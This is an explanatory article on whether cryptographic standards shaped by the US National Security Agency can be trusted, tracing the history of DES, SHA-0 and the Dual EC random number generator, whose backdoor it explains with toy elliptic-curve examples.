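# Trust in technical standards set by national security agencies, from cryptography to AI safety

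## What it means to trust a technical standard

A technical standard is a published or agreed specification that many parties follow so that their products work together or meet a common level of safety. Examples include the A4 paper size and the method a web browser uses to scramble a card number before sending it to a shop. For most standards, the only question of trust is whether the people who wrote them were competent. Cryptography, the use of codes to keep information secret and unaltered, is a harder case because some of its most widely used standards came from, or passed through, agencies whose work includes reading other people's communications. These security agencies are government bodies for intelligence or communications security, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) or Britain's GCHQ.

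Since the 1970s, critics have suspected the NSA of weakening standards it helped shape, and sometimes they were right. In 2013, leaked NSA documents pointed to a backdoor in Dual EC, a US standard for generating random numbers. A backdoor is a deliberate weakness that lets those who know a secret bypass a system's protection. Other suspicions have since become much less convincing. The NSA now also helps test advanced AI models, which raises similar doubts.

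### Who issues standards, and how they spread

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the US Department of Commerce, writes cryptographic standards for the federal government. The most formal are the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which bind federal agencies except on national security systems such as military and intelligence networks. According to NIST's account of its own procedures (2016), everyone else adopts them voluntarily.

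The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private organisation that represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet protocols, including TLS, which protects web traffic. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) sets standards for mobile phone networks and digital radio.

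Standards bodies differ a good deal in who gets to see a draft. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022), a study of how NIST kept its standing after 2013, points out that ANSI membership costs too much for most universities and that ISO admits only national standards bodies. Academic cryptographers, who do much of the work of checking proposals at NIST, therefore have little part in ANSI or ISO.

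Technical standards spread largely through procurement. In 1977 NIST published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method for encrypting data. Manufacturers built it into the computers they sold to federal agencies, and sold the same equipment to industry and sometimes to foreign governments. ANSI adopted DES in 1981, and banks began using it. Certification also spreads standards, because a manufacturer that wants a certificate of conformity with a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) has to build in the approved methods, whether or not its other customers care.

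Standards are then built into other standards. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES, is now in an ISO standard and is the preferred method for securing Wi-Fi. Version 1.2 of TLS requires every conforming program to include it. By this stage, almost nobody chooses an encryption method themselves. A browser and a website select one in a fraction of a second from a short list that other people wrote, and someone paying a bill online has usually never heard of AES.

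### The cryptography in brief

A cipher uses a key, a number that its users keep secret, to turn readable data into unreadable data and back again. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that the method should be public, so that anyone can look for faults in it. If the cipher is good, an attacker can do no better than try every key, so the length of the key determines how much work an attack takes. DES has 56-bit keys, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Kostyuk and Landau recount that in 1998 a purpose-built machine costing $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours. AES keys have at least 128 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

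A hash function compresses an input of any length into a short output. The output is easy to calculate, but nobody should be able to work back from it to an input, or find two inputs that produce the same output.

Cryptographic keys have to be unpredictable, so systems use a random number generator to make them. Physical noise yields truly random bits, but too slowly for modern traffic, so software uses a fixed calculation to stretch a short random number, the seed, into a long stream of bits. The stream should look random to anyone without the seed. An attacker who can reconstruct the generator's internal state can compute the rest of the stream, including the keys, without attacking the cipher.

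AES uses the same key at both ends. Two strangers on the internet share no key, so they need public-key cryptography, in which each party has a private key and a matching public key that anyone may see. Many systems generate this pair using an elliptic curve. The curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where x and y are whole numbers and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime p. A fixed rule adds two points to give a third point on the curve. Multiplying a point P by a number k means adding k copies of P.

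A toy example shows why this is useful. Take a = 2, b = 2 and p = 17. The point P = (5, 1) lies on the curve. To reach 9P, double three times and then add P once:

- 2P = (6, 3)
- 4P = (3, 1)
- 8P = (13, 7)
- 9P = (7, 6)

That took four steps, but someone who sees only (5, 1) and (7, 6) has to find the 9. A little trial and error is enough on this curve, but real standards use primes of around 256 bits. Multiplying then takes a few hundred steps, while the best published general method for recovering k on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. So k can serve as the private key and kP as the public one.

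The prime, the curve and the starting point are constants, fixed numbers that a standard sets for all its users. Whoever picks them may know more about them than anyone else. Suppose a standard contains two points, P and Q, and its author made Q by multiplying P by a secret number. The author then knows a number that other people cannot feasibly recover. The worry about Dual EC was that its author knew such a number.

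### NIST, the NSA and the law

The NSA both protects its own country's communications and reads those of others. NIST has no interception role. The division of labour between them goes back to the early 1970s, when the US government wanted a cipher for sensitive data outside the national security agencies. The NSA had the expertise but, according to Kostyuk and Landau, did not want its design techniques to become public. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, took on the task. It employed no cryptographers in 1973, so the NSA had to evaluate the submissions.

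Congress put NIST explicitly in charge with the Computer Security Act of 1987, and told it to draw on the NSA for technical advice and assistance. Two years later the agencies signed a memorandum that went further, creating a working group with three members from each side and letting either side take disputes up to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense. Although this was balanced on paper, Kostyuk and Landau think Defense was very likely to win any such appeal because it could invoke national security.

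The *Computer standards program* section of the current U.S. Code requires NIST to consult other agencies as it develops standards, including the NSA, the Department of Energy and the Government Accountability Office. The stated purposes are to avoid duplicated effort and to keep civilian standards complementary to those for national security systems. NIST must also let the public comment on proposals. A companion section reserves at least one seat for the NSA on the advisory board that reviews proposed standards. The consultation clause does not give the NSA a veto, so NIST may disagree with the agency after consulting it.

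The value of NIST's freedom to disagree with the NSA depends on whether NIST has enough expertise to do so, and its computer security division was short of money for decades. NIST now says in-house expertise is essential to its work. Its technical staff meet with their NSA counterparts every month, and NSA employees may co-write standards or submit designs. NIST promises to credit the NSA as designer in such cases, even when the law forbids naming the individuals. It also acknowledges that its mission of promoting strong cryptography may conflict with other agencies' law enforcement and national security missions, but says it makes its decisions independently.

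### Relying, trusting and checking

People who say they "trust" AES may mean quite different things. At minimum, they mean that they rely on it, acting on the supposition that it will work. A hospital that sends patient records over an AES-encrypted link relies on AES, whatever its managers think of the US government. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that when people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Someone who doubts the cipher inside a payment terminal cannot make it safe, as they could by boiling suspect tap water, and can only avoid it by paying in cash.

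Trusting whoever wrote a standard involves more than relying on the standard. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier observed that we can keep relying on people we no longer trust. After someone poisons food on a local shop's shelves, customers may have to keep buying there, but they now count on the security guards rather than on anyone's good will. Baier defined trust as accepting vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will. A standard is a document and has no will, so in this sense its users can trust only its author. Like the broken alarm clock in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, a standard can disappoint but not betray them. A software firm that adopts a NIST cipher on NIST's recommendation, without studying the design, trusts NIST in Baier's sense.

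Baier also treats trust as having three parts, in which A trusts B with C. The third part matters a great deal when B is a security agency. A bank might sensibly trust the NSA to pick a cipher that foreign governments cannot break, without trusting it to pick one that the NSA itself cannot break.

A standard's author is trustworthy if it has the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify trust. Pollsters can measure trust fairly easily, but trustworthiness is harder to establish because, as O'Neill points out in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Trust and trustworthiness often don't match. In 1994 NIST approved an NSA-backed method for digital signatures (calculations that prove who sent a message) over RSA, the method that industry already used. NIST seemed to outsiders to be ignoring public comment, but Kostyuk and Landau report that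 its members of the joint working group had argued for RSA. The NSA's members opposed it, and a senior NIST official, Raymond Kammer, sided with the NSA. Outsiders had underrated NIST's staff, but they were closer to right about the institution, because an institution with honest and competent employees is still not reliable if it overrides their advice whenever the NSA objects.

O'Neill says we don't need trust where we have guarantees or proofs, and Baier (1991), in *Trust*, calls trust an alternative to vigilance. Engineers can check some properties of a cryptographic standard for themselves. For example, mathematicians know of certain families of elliptic curves that are easy to break, and it is easy to test whether a curve belongs to one. An engineer who doesn't trust the NSA at all can run the test on an NSA-supplied curve and believe the result.

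The test covers only published weaknesses. If the author knows of another family of weak curves, a curve from that family will still pass, so the engineer has to ask how the author chose the curve. Most users cannot run even this simple test. They rely on experts at universities and companies in many countries, any of whom could build a reputation by publishing a flaw. They are still trusting others, but these experts have no common reason to keep quiet. This trust is justified only if the experts have examined the standard. O'Neill remarks that reading extra copies of a newspaper does not make it more credible, and the silence of cryptographers who never read a standard is likewise no evidence that the standard is sound.

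### Four questions to ask of any standard

These distinctions suggest four things to find out:

- Does the author gain from a flaw?
- Can outsiders check the standard?
- Who controls its use and any changes to it?
- What happens when someone finds a fault?

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin argues that I can trust you if you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. NIST is in roughly that position, since it wants the world to use its standards and its *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* page calls trust crucial to their adoption. The NSA is partly in that position too, because it approved AES for classified data, in implementations that it certifies, so a weak AES would expose American secrets.

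The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such an interest may cover only some of what the trusting party cares about. In cryptography, an agency that uses a cipher itself wants the cipher to resist every other attacker, but a backdoor that only the agency can open is compatible with that interest. An agency's own use of a standard is therefore good evidence against an ordinary weakness, but much poorer evidence against one that can be exploited only with a secret key.

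Outsiders can check some standards more thoroughly than others. At a minimum, the text must be published, but reviewers also need time and an explanation of the designers' choices. NIST has committed to analysing any constants in a proposed design and explaining every substantive change to a draft, with comment periods that typically run from 30 to 90 days. A nominally public draft may still get hardly any scrutiny if its early development takes place in a committee that few researchers can afford to join.

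A government can make a standard compulsory for its own purchases, and a patent holder can charge for a standard's use or refuse to allow it. NIST prefers designs free of patent royalties because it has noticed that they spread more easily, but it may choose a patented design if the technical benefits outweigh the cost. The Secretary of Commerce approves each FIPS. Standards change through periodic review, and in a call for comments on its key-management guidance, NIST (2025) promised to post the responses it received.

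The end of DES shows the process for dealing with faults working well. In 1997 thousands of computers linked over the internet found a DES key in 96 days. NIST called for a replacement the same year and approved AES in 2001. Everybody could see what was wrong with DES and judge how quickly to move. A fault that only a security agency knows about is much harder to deal with. Kostyuk and Landau describe a worry during the selection of AES that the NSA might tell NIST of a classified weakness in one of the candidates, leaving NIST unable to explain why it dropped that candidate. This did not happen. Under the rules of 2016, NIST would make every effort to publish a meaningful summary of restricted information that affected a standard, but outsiders could not tell an honest summary from a pretext.

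## Agencies that both make and break codes

An outsider who cannot tell an honest explanation from a pretext has to fall back on motive, and the NSA's motives are mixed. Its dual mission, to protect American communications and to read other people's, gives it reasons both to strengthen a standard and to weaken it. Critics argue from this to distrust in four steps:

1. The agency gains from a weakness in a standard if nobody else can use it.
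2. It can get such a weakness into a standard.
3. Outsiders may not find it.
4. So the agency's authorship is a reason to distrust a standard.

This argument rests on the agency's conflict of interest, so it does not require evidence that the agency has cheated. Auditors may not own shares in their clients, however honest they are, for much the same reason.

### Motive and opportunity

NSA officials have disagreed about how much the agency gains from weak public cryptography. According to a declassified top secret NSA history, they were divided over whether to help NIST with a civilian cipher in the early 1970s. A good cipher threatened the agency's interception work because Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists might adopt it. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting US government and defence industry phone calls on a large scale, which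 was a reason to improve encryption at home. The agency decided to help, and its staff then turned to "minimizing the damage".

So the NSA had competing interests in weak and secure cryptography. Documents leaked in 2013 confirm its interest in weak cryptography for more recent years. Kostyuk and Landau quote one that lists, among the agency's aims, shaping the world market in commercial cryptography to make it "more tractable" to NSA codebreaking.

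The NSA has also had plenty of opportunity to influence NIST's standards. While NIST was preparing its cipher, NSA scientists moved back and forth between the two agencies. Later, the 1989 memorandum made the NSA's deputy director for information security the contact for the joint working group. Kostyuk and Landau found that the NSA had filled this nominally defensive post with someone from the interception side.

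Outsiders are more likely to notice a planted weakness when more of them are looking. In *Standardization for the black hat*, a satirical talk addressed to would-be saboteurs, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein points out that a NIST competition for a new hash function occupied 200 cryptographers for years. NIST published about a dozen other cryptographic documents over the same period. Reviewers caught a severe flaw in one proposed encryption method, EAX Prime, just before NIST standardised it, but they didn't find an error in the security proofs for another, GCM, until years after its standardisation. Bernstein blames overload for the delay. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted these flaws, but reviewers could have missed a planted one in the same way.

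### Weaknesses for "nobody but us"

The usual defence of the NSA is that promoting weak standards would harm its own side. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) argues that the agency has no interest in backing a system it knows to be weak. Outside critics would probably find the weakness, and the NSA would lose its credibility. Adversaries would probably find it too, and could then attack American users, including the government. Neal Koblitz is not a neutral party, since he co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, which the NSA promoted. The government would also be only partly exposed, because the NSA keeps a separate set of algorithms, Suite A, for the most secret communications.

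Defenders also say that the NSA knows more about breaking ciphers than outsiders do, so a standard written without its help may contain weaknesses that it would have spotted. This is a good reason to ask for the agency's advice but not to accept it unexamined, because the same greater expertise would help the agency hide a weakness.

The argument about self-sabotage assumes that whatever the NSA can exploit, others can too. Intelligence officials have a phrase for the exception: a weakness that "nobody but us" can use, or NOBUS. The exclusivity can come from several places:

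- **A secret number.** In Dual EC, as Koblitz and Menezes explain, anyone without the NSA's number faced a generator as strong as an honest one, however good their mathematicians.
- **Money.** An attack may need a machine that only a rich state can afford.
- **Knowledge.** The agency may have a technique that nobody else has discovered.

As long as only the agency can exploit a weakness in a standard, the government's own use of that standard gives others little assurance. How long the agency keeps this advantage depends on its source. A secret number works until someone leaks or steals it. The advantage of a larger budget shrinks every year as computers get cheaper, and outside researchers may discover a secret technique on their own. Koblitz and Menezes, for instance, find it hard to believe that the NSA had a general method of breaking elliptic curves in the early 1990s that nobody outside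 had thought of two decades later.

### The Data Encryption Standard: the tables

DES is the hard case both for people who trust the NSA with standards and for people who don't, because the agency made it stronger in one respect and weaker in another. It began as Lucifer, a cipher that IBM had supplied to Lloyds Bank for cash dispensers. Walter Tuchman led IBM's work on a modified version, and the NSA gave him a security clearance and worked on the design with him. The version NIST published had a short key and a set of tables that IBM would not fully explain.

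DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, splitting them into two halves and scrambling them in 16 rounds. Each round combines one half with 48 bits of the key, passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, and mixes the output into the other half. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. A saboteur would target the S-boxes first because they are the only nonlinear part of DES, and badly chosen tables would reduce the whole cipher to equations that are easy to solve.

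Critics suspected that the NSA had done just that. At a workshop in 1977, IBM said that the NSA's testing had revealed sensitive information and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it publicly. This explanation was true, but a guilty party would have given the same one.

The explanation became checkable around 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. Let a and b be the bits from each message that are about to meet the key bits k. DES combines them by exclusive OR (written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The S-box therefore receives a ⊕ k for one message and b ⊕ k for the other, and the difference between these is:

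(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Because the key has cancelled out, the attacker knows how the two inputs to the S-box differed, though not the inputs themselves. This makes the output difference partly predictable. In the first S-box, 32 pairs of inputs have the difference 110100, and eight of those pairs produce the output difference 0010, so a guess of 0010 is right a quarter of the time. By chaining such guesses through the rounds, the attacker can predict a difference near the end of encryption. A correct prediction reveals part of the key.

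Don Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and his IBM colleagues had known of this attack by 1974 and designed the S-boxes to resist it. One rule was that no output difference could come from more than eight of the 32 pairs. Others forced differences to spread into more S-boxes as the rounds went on. The attacker's best remaining pattern involves three S-boxes in every second round, with this chance of success each time:

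7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

The pattern has to hold for 12 rounds, so the attacker must get this right six times in a row. The chance of that is about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, and Biham and Shamir's attack needs about that many chosen messages. These total more than a million gigabytes, and the victim's machine would have to encrypt them all, so in practice trying every key is easier.

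Coppersmith says IBM kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA because it worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage if IBM had published it. He helped design the S-boxes and admits to strong opinions about DES, but readers can check the quality of the S-boxes themselves by counting the pairs in the published tables.

Who deserves the credit is less clear. Coppersmith describes the attack as well known to IBM's team. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, Tuchman told a workshop that he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about. According to the NSA's history, the agency worked closely with IBM to strengthen them. The protection was also incomplete. Coppersmith could not recall any design rule aimed fully at linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that Mitsuru Matsui discovered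 in the early 1990s, although a weaker rule helped. The NSA may not have known of that attack, or may have known and said nothing. The gap made little difference to users, because this attack was also harder to carry out than a search through the keys.

### The Data Encryption Standard: the key

The critics were right that the NSA wanted a shorter key. The NSA history describes officials asking whether a public cipher could withstand everything except massive brute force, yet be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by sophisticated and expensive means. The agency pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. The history was written for insiders, so there was little reason to invent either the pressure over the key or the help with the tables.

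The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave the public a milder account in its *Unclassified Summary* (1978). It said the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", helped indirectly with the S-boxes and did not tamper with the design in any way. These findings are consistent only if shortening a key doesn't count as tampering. The committee also said that IBM had made all the decisions and that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. The recommendation is good evidence that the agency knew of no cheap way to break DES, but it is no evidence against an attack that the NSA could afford and thieves could not.

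Experts disagreed about how expensive it would be to search all the keys. At a NIST workshop in 1976, most participants who gave estimates thought that a machine to do this would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and need between six months and ten years for each search. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could complete a search in a day. NIST officials correctly said that their existing equipment would need 17,000 years, but the critics were worried about equipment built for the job.

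The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group known as the EFF, settled the matter in 1998 with the machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. It tested 88 billion keys a second and took less than a year to build. At that speed it had covered about a quarter of the possible keys when it reached the right one. The same arithmetic shows what was at stake in the bargaining between IBM and the NSA:

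| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the 1998 machine to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits (the NSA's proposal) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits (the compromise) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits (before the cut) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 years |

Six months later, the machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers together found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF 1999).

The two interventions make sense together. Strengthening the tables closed shortcuts that a clever attacker with little money might have used, while shortening the key kept the remaining route within reach of a rich one. At least in intention, DES was a "nobody but us" design that relied on the expense of breaking it, though it is unclear whether the NSA went on to read DES traffic this way. That protection was bound to fail as computing got cheaper. Most of the scientists whom the Senate committee consulted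 reasonably thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years, but it was still a federal standard 23 years after its adoption. By late 1997, on figures the EFF cites, 466 American and 281 foreign products contained it. Users could run DES three times with different keys, as its designers had foreseen, but only if they knew they needed the extra protection.

### The correction to SHA-0

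In May 1993 NIST adopted the Secure Hash Standard, a hash function designed by the NSA and now known as SHA-0. Less than a year later, NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a "minor flaw" that made it less secure than they had thought. It did not describe the flaw. The remedy was tiny. SHA-0 takes sixteen 32-bit words of a message, W₀ to W₁₅, and stretches them to eighty with this rule:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₃ ⊕ Wₜ₋₈ ⊕ Wₜ₋₁₄ ⊕ Wₜ₋₁₆

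The corrected version, SHA-1, computes the same value and then moves every bit one place to the left, with the leftmost bit moving to the right-hand end. *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994), a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, put the difference at one extra line of assembly language. The shift matters because it mixes the 32 bit positions at this stage. Under the old rule, the first bit of each new word depends only on the first bits of earlier words, the second only on second bits, and so on.

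The government gave no such account. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995) describes the shift and adds only that it improves security. The change appears to have strengthened the standard, even though critics warn about this kind of unexplained NSA change to a published formula. In August 2004, as NIST (2004) acknowledged, researchers announced that they had broken SHA-0, while the full SHA-1 had not been broken. Koblitz and Menezes think the NSA had probably found the same attack a decade earlier. SHA-1 lasted until 2017, when researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 output.

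SHA-0 weakens the case for relying on the NSA's expertise, since the agency designed and released a hash function with a flaw in it. But it also supports the view that the NSA has no use for a weakness that others can find. SHA-0 had no secret number that would have kept rivals from exploiting the flaw, and the agency repaired it within two years despite some embarrassment.

### What authorship shows

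The NSA's involvement alone is not enough to condemn a standard. Its work on the S-boxes of DES and its correction to SHA-0 both protected users. Supporters of the rival RSA method campaigned against the agency's Digital Signature Algorithm in the 1990s under the slogan "No Back Door", but according to Koblitz and Menezes they offered no evidence of one, and in the two decades that followed nobody found a way to put one in.

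The NSA's past help is no better a guide to whether its standards can be trusted, because the same people who helped with the DES S-boxes wanted a 48-bit key. Koblitz and Menezes suggest judging standards by their date instead. They argue that the agency's defensive side was strong in the 1990s and lost influence after the attacks of September 2001, so later abuses are weak evidence about earlier standards. This argument has some merit, but the bargaining over DES took place in the 1970s, and outsiders usually learn which side had more influence only decades later.

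When the NSA writes a standard, it has a motive to weaken it and the skill to do so. That is reason enough to examine the standard closely and to ask who could afford to break it, what its constants are for and why its designers made each choice, but it does not show whether the standard contains a weakness. In 1976 the critics of DES had no access to the NSA's internal work, and they misjudged the S-boxes, whose design rules were secret. They judged the key much more accurately, because the standard gave its length and they could work out the price of an attack themselves.

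## Dual EC, a standard with a hidden key

The NSA designed Dual EC, a random number generator, in the early 2000s. Its weakness was visible, as DES's short key had been, but outsiders could tell only that somebody might be able to exploit it. The standard printed two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Some number always connects two such points, and anyone who knows that number can predict the generator's output. Nobody can tell from the standard whether its author knew the number.

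### One round of the generator

Dual EC keeps a secret number s, called the state, and replaces it after each block of output. If x(A) means the first coordinate of a point A, then each round, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set it out, does two things:

- It outputs x(sQ), after dropping the top 16 bits.
- It makes x(sP) the new state.

The standard offers three curves. On the smallest, P-256, a coordinate has 256 bits, so each round yields 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

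Eavesdroppers can see some of this output. When a browser connects to a website over TLS, each side sends the other an unencrypted random number, then draws secret keys from the same generator. This is safe as long as nobody can work out the generator's state from its output. Recovering the state s from the point sQ means undoing a multiplication on the curve, which is infeasible on an ordinary computer.

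But the attacker doesn't need s. The next state is enough, and it depends on sP. Suppose the attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

Multiplying the output point by d therefore gives the point whose first coordinate is the next state. The attacker can then compute the same later outputs as the victim's generator and use them to compute the keys.

Such a d always exists because P-256 has a prime number of points, so every point except the curve's zero is a multiple of every other. Outsiders cannot feasibly find d from P and Q, but an author who made Q by multiplying P by a chosen number can calculate d instantly.

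### A worked example

The toy curve from earlier, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with remainders after division by 17, contains the point P = (5, 1). Since 19P is zero, 20P = P. The author secretly computes Q = 10P = (7, 11). Then 2Q = 20P = P, so the hidden key is d = 2. The author publishes P and Q but keeps d secret.

Suppose a victim's generator is in state 8:

| Calculation | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 8Q | (3, 1) | Output 3 |
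| 8P | (13, 7) | New state 13 |
| 13Q | (10, 11) | Output 10 |

The attacker sees the first output, 3, and puts x = 3 into the equation of the curve. This gives 27 + 6 + 2 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17, so y is either 1 or 16. The attacker picks (3, 1) and multiplies it by d, which here means doubling it. The result is (13, 7), so the victim's new state is 13. The attacker can then compute 13Q and predict the next output, 10. Picking (3, 16) would have given (13, 10), which has the same first coordinate, so either value of y works.

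The toy generator outputs the whole coordinate, but the real one omits 16 bits, so an attacker has to try all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values for them. The attacker can discard about half immediately because no point on the curve has the resulting coordinate. On the toy curve, for example, coordinates fit in five bits. If the generator dropped the top two, an output of 3 could have come from x = 3 or x = 11. But 11³ + 2 × 11 + 2 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 17, and no square leaves that remainder, so x must be 3.

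On the real curve this leaves roughly 2¹⁵ candidates. The attacker computes the next output for each and compares it with what the victim sends. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, in which the Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson publicised the attack, reports tests with a Q they had made themselves. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They suggested dropping half of each coordinate instead of 16 bits, which would have left 2¹²⁸ possibilities, too many to search.

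Hales's *The NSA Back Door to NIST* explains that the back door is a form of the well-known Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two people agree on a secret over a public channel. One publishes dQ, the other publishes sQ, and both can then compute dsQ, while a listener who has seen both messages cannot. With Dual EC, the standard's author sends the first message by publishing P = dQ in the standard. The user unknowingly sends the second by using the generator.

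### Three standards bodies

An ANSI committee for the banking industry began work on random number generation around 1998 and made little progress for years. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined in 2003, recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the work became mainly a US government effort, run by NIST and the NSA with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency. NIST also published the material as Special Publication 800-90, partly because academics could not get ANSI's drafts. The NSA contributed two of the publication's four generators, including Dual EC.

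Meanwhile, ISO was writing its own standard, without Dual EC. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted on the 2003 draft supported it, and only the United States objected to the whole document. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the United States attached a 153-page replacement based on the ANSI draft, which contained Dual EC with the same P and Q that NIST later published. ISO based its final standard, issued in 2005, on the American text. This was probably the "challenge in finesse" described in an NSA memo that the *New York Times* quoted in 2013.

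Several NSA employees took part in a NIST workshop in July 2004, but Don Johnson of the company Entrust presented Dual EC. Johnson conceded that it was slow but said it offered "increased assurance". A cautious designer could reasonably accept a slow generator if breaking it provably meant solving a famous hard problem. But the cryptographer Matthew Green complains in Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* that nobody supplied a proof for the complete generator, and that without one there was no reason to use it.

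NIST was in no position to press the point. Kelsey wrote in an internal draft that the mathematics had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys".

In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is what an attacker needs. Johnson added that Q could also be generated in a standard, reproducible way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. One such method is to hash a published seed and use the result as Q's first coordinate. Nobody can make a hash function produce a chosen point, so the standard's author would not know d either. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

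Others on the ANSI committee did understand the attack. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had described it in a patent filing by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson reported it to ANSI the same year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted devices already using them to qualify for certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. According to Kelsey's slides, the committee discussed the attack, but it "didn't seem like a real threat". The slides also call replacing the points with verifiably random ones the obvious choice, but at least one vendor had already built the original points into a product, so the committee kept them and made new ones optional.

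In practice, the option to generate new points was of little use. NIST advised against it, supposedly because users might pick weak points, and required the original points in any product seeking certification under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic equipment. As far as Kelsey knows, nobody ever used the official procedure to generate their own.

### Warnings in 2006 and 2007

NIST published its draft in December 2005 and gave the public six and a half weeks to comment. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed that the output was biased, and two Dutch researchers, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, improved the attack in May. Cryptography Engineering puts an attacker's chance of predicting the next bits at around 0.1%. A bias that small would hardly have mattered to most users, but it disqualifies a cryptographic generator. It arose because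 each round released too much of the coordinate. Releasing far less would have stopped these attacks and closed the back door, which nobody had yet announced.

NIST published the standard in June 2006 without removing the bias. Gjøsteen's paper had missed the deadline for comments, but Bernstein and colleagues found that NIST had acted on other late comments, including one from Johnson on 31 March.

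The next revision made Dual EC easier to exploit. Programs may mix extra data, such as the time, into the state s before each request for random numbers. Under the 2006 rules, this often defeated an attacker who knew d. The attacker could work out sP from a single block of output but couldn't use it, because the program changed s before multiplying by P. In March 2007 NIST added another multiplication by P at the end of each request, before any new data was mixed in. The attacker could now recover the resulting state and had only to guess the extra data. NIST said the change was meant to protect past output if someone stole the state. That is a legitimate aim, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster way to achieve it that would not have helped the attacker.

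Shumow and Ferguson presented their attack that August in a short talk at the Crypto conference in California. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and didn't know whether the designer had known about the problem. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, told *Wired* readers to avoid Dual EC under any circumstances (*Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, 2007). But he was puzzled, because the weakness was public and "rather obvious" and the generator was too slow for anyone to choose willingly.

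NIST wrote to Schneier that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. But nobody outside the NSA could show that the agency had kept d unless somebody leaked it. NIST could instead have asked for evidence that nobody had the number, which generating Q from a published seed would have provided.

### The 2013 disclosures and RSA Security

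By the end of 2007 most cryptographers considered Dual EC dead. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a $250 million-a-year programme to influence commercial products and make them easier to exploit. The *Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 standard, and that two Microsoft cryptographers had found the weakness in 2007. The *Times* did not name the standard, but the description fits Dual EC.

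NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a site run by some of the researchers who studied the generator, NIST removed it from a draft revision in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015.

Dual EC was in dozens of certified cryptographic libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use for encryption. It was the default in one of them, BSAFE. RSA Security, which made BSAFE, had led the opposition to the NSA's plans for wiretap-ready chips in the 1990s. Menn (2013) reported for Reuters, in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year.

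The report of the payment relies on two unnamed sources. RSA "categorically" denied a secret contract to adopt a "known flawed" generator, and said it had never entered into any contract with the intention of weakening its products. But as iMore's *RSA refutes 'secret contract' deal with NSA* observed, it did not deny taking the money. The report and the denial may well both be true. RSA says it chose Dual EC as the default in 2004, before anyone had published an attack, and several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company by presenting Dual EC as a technical advance.

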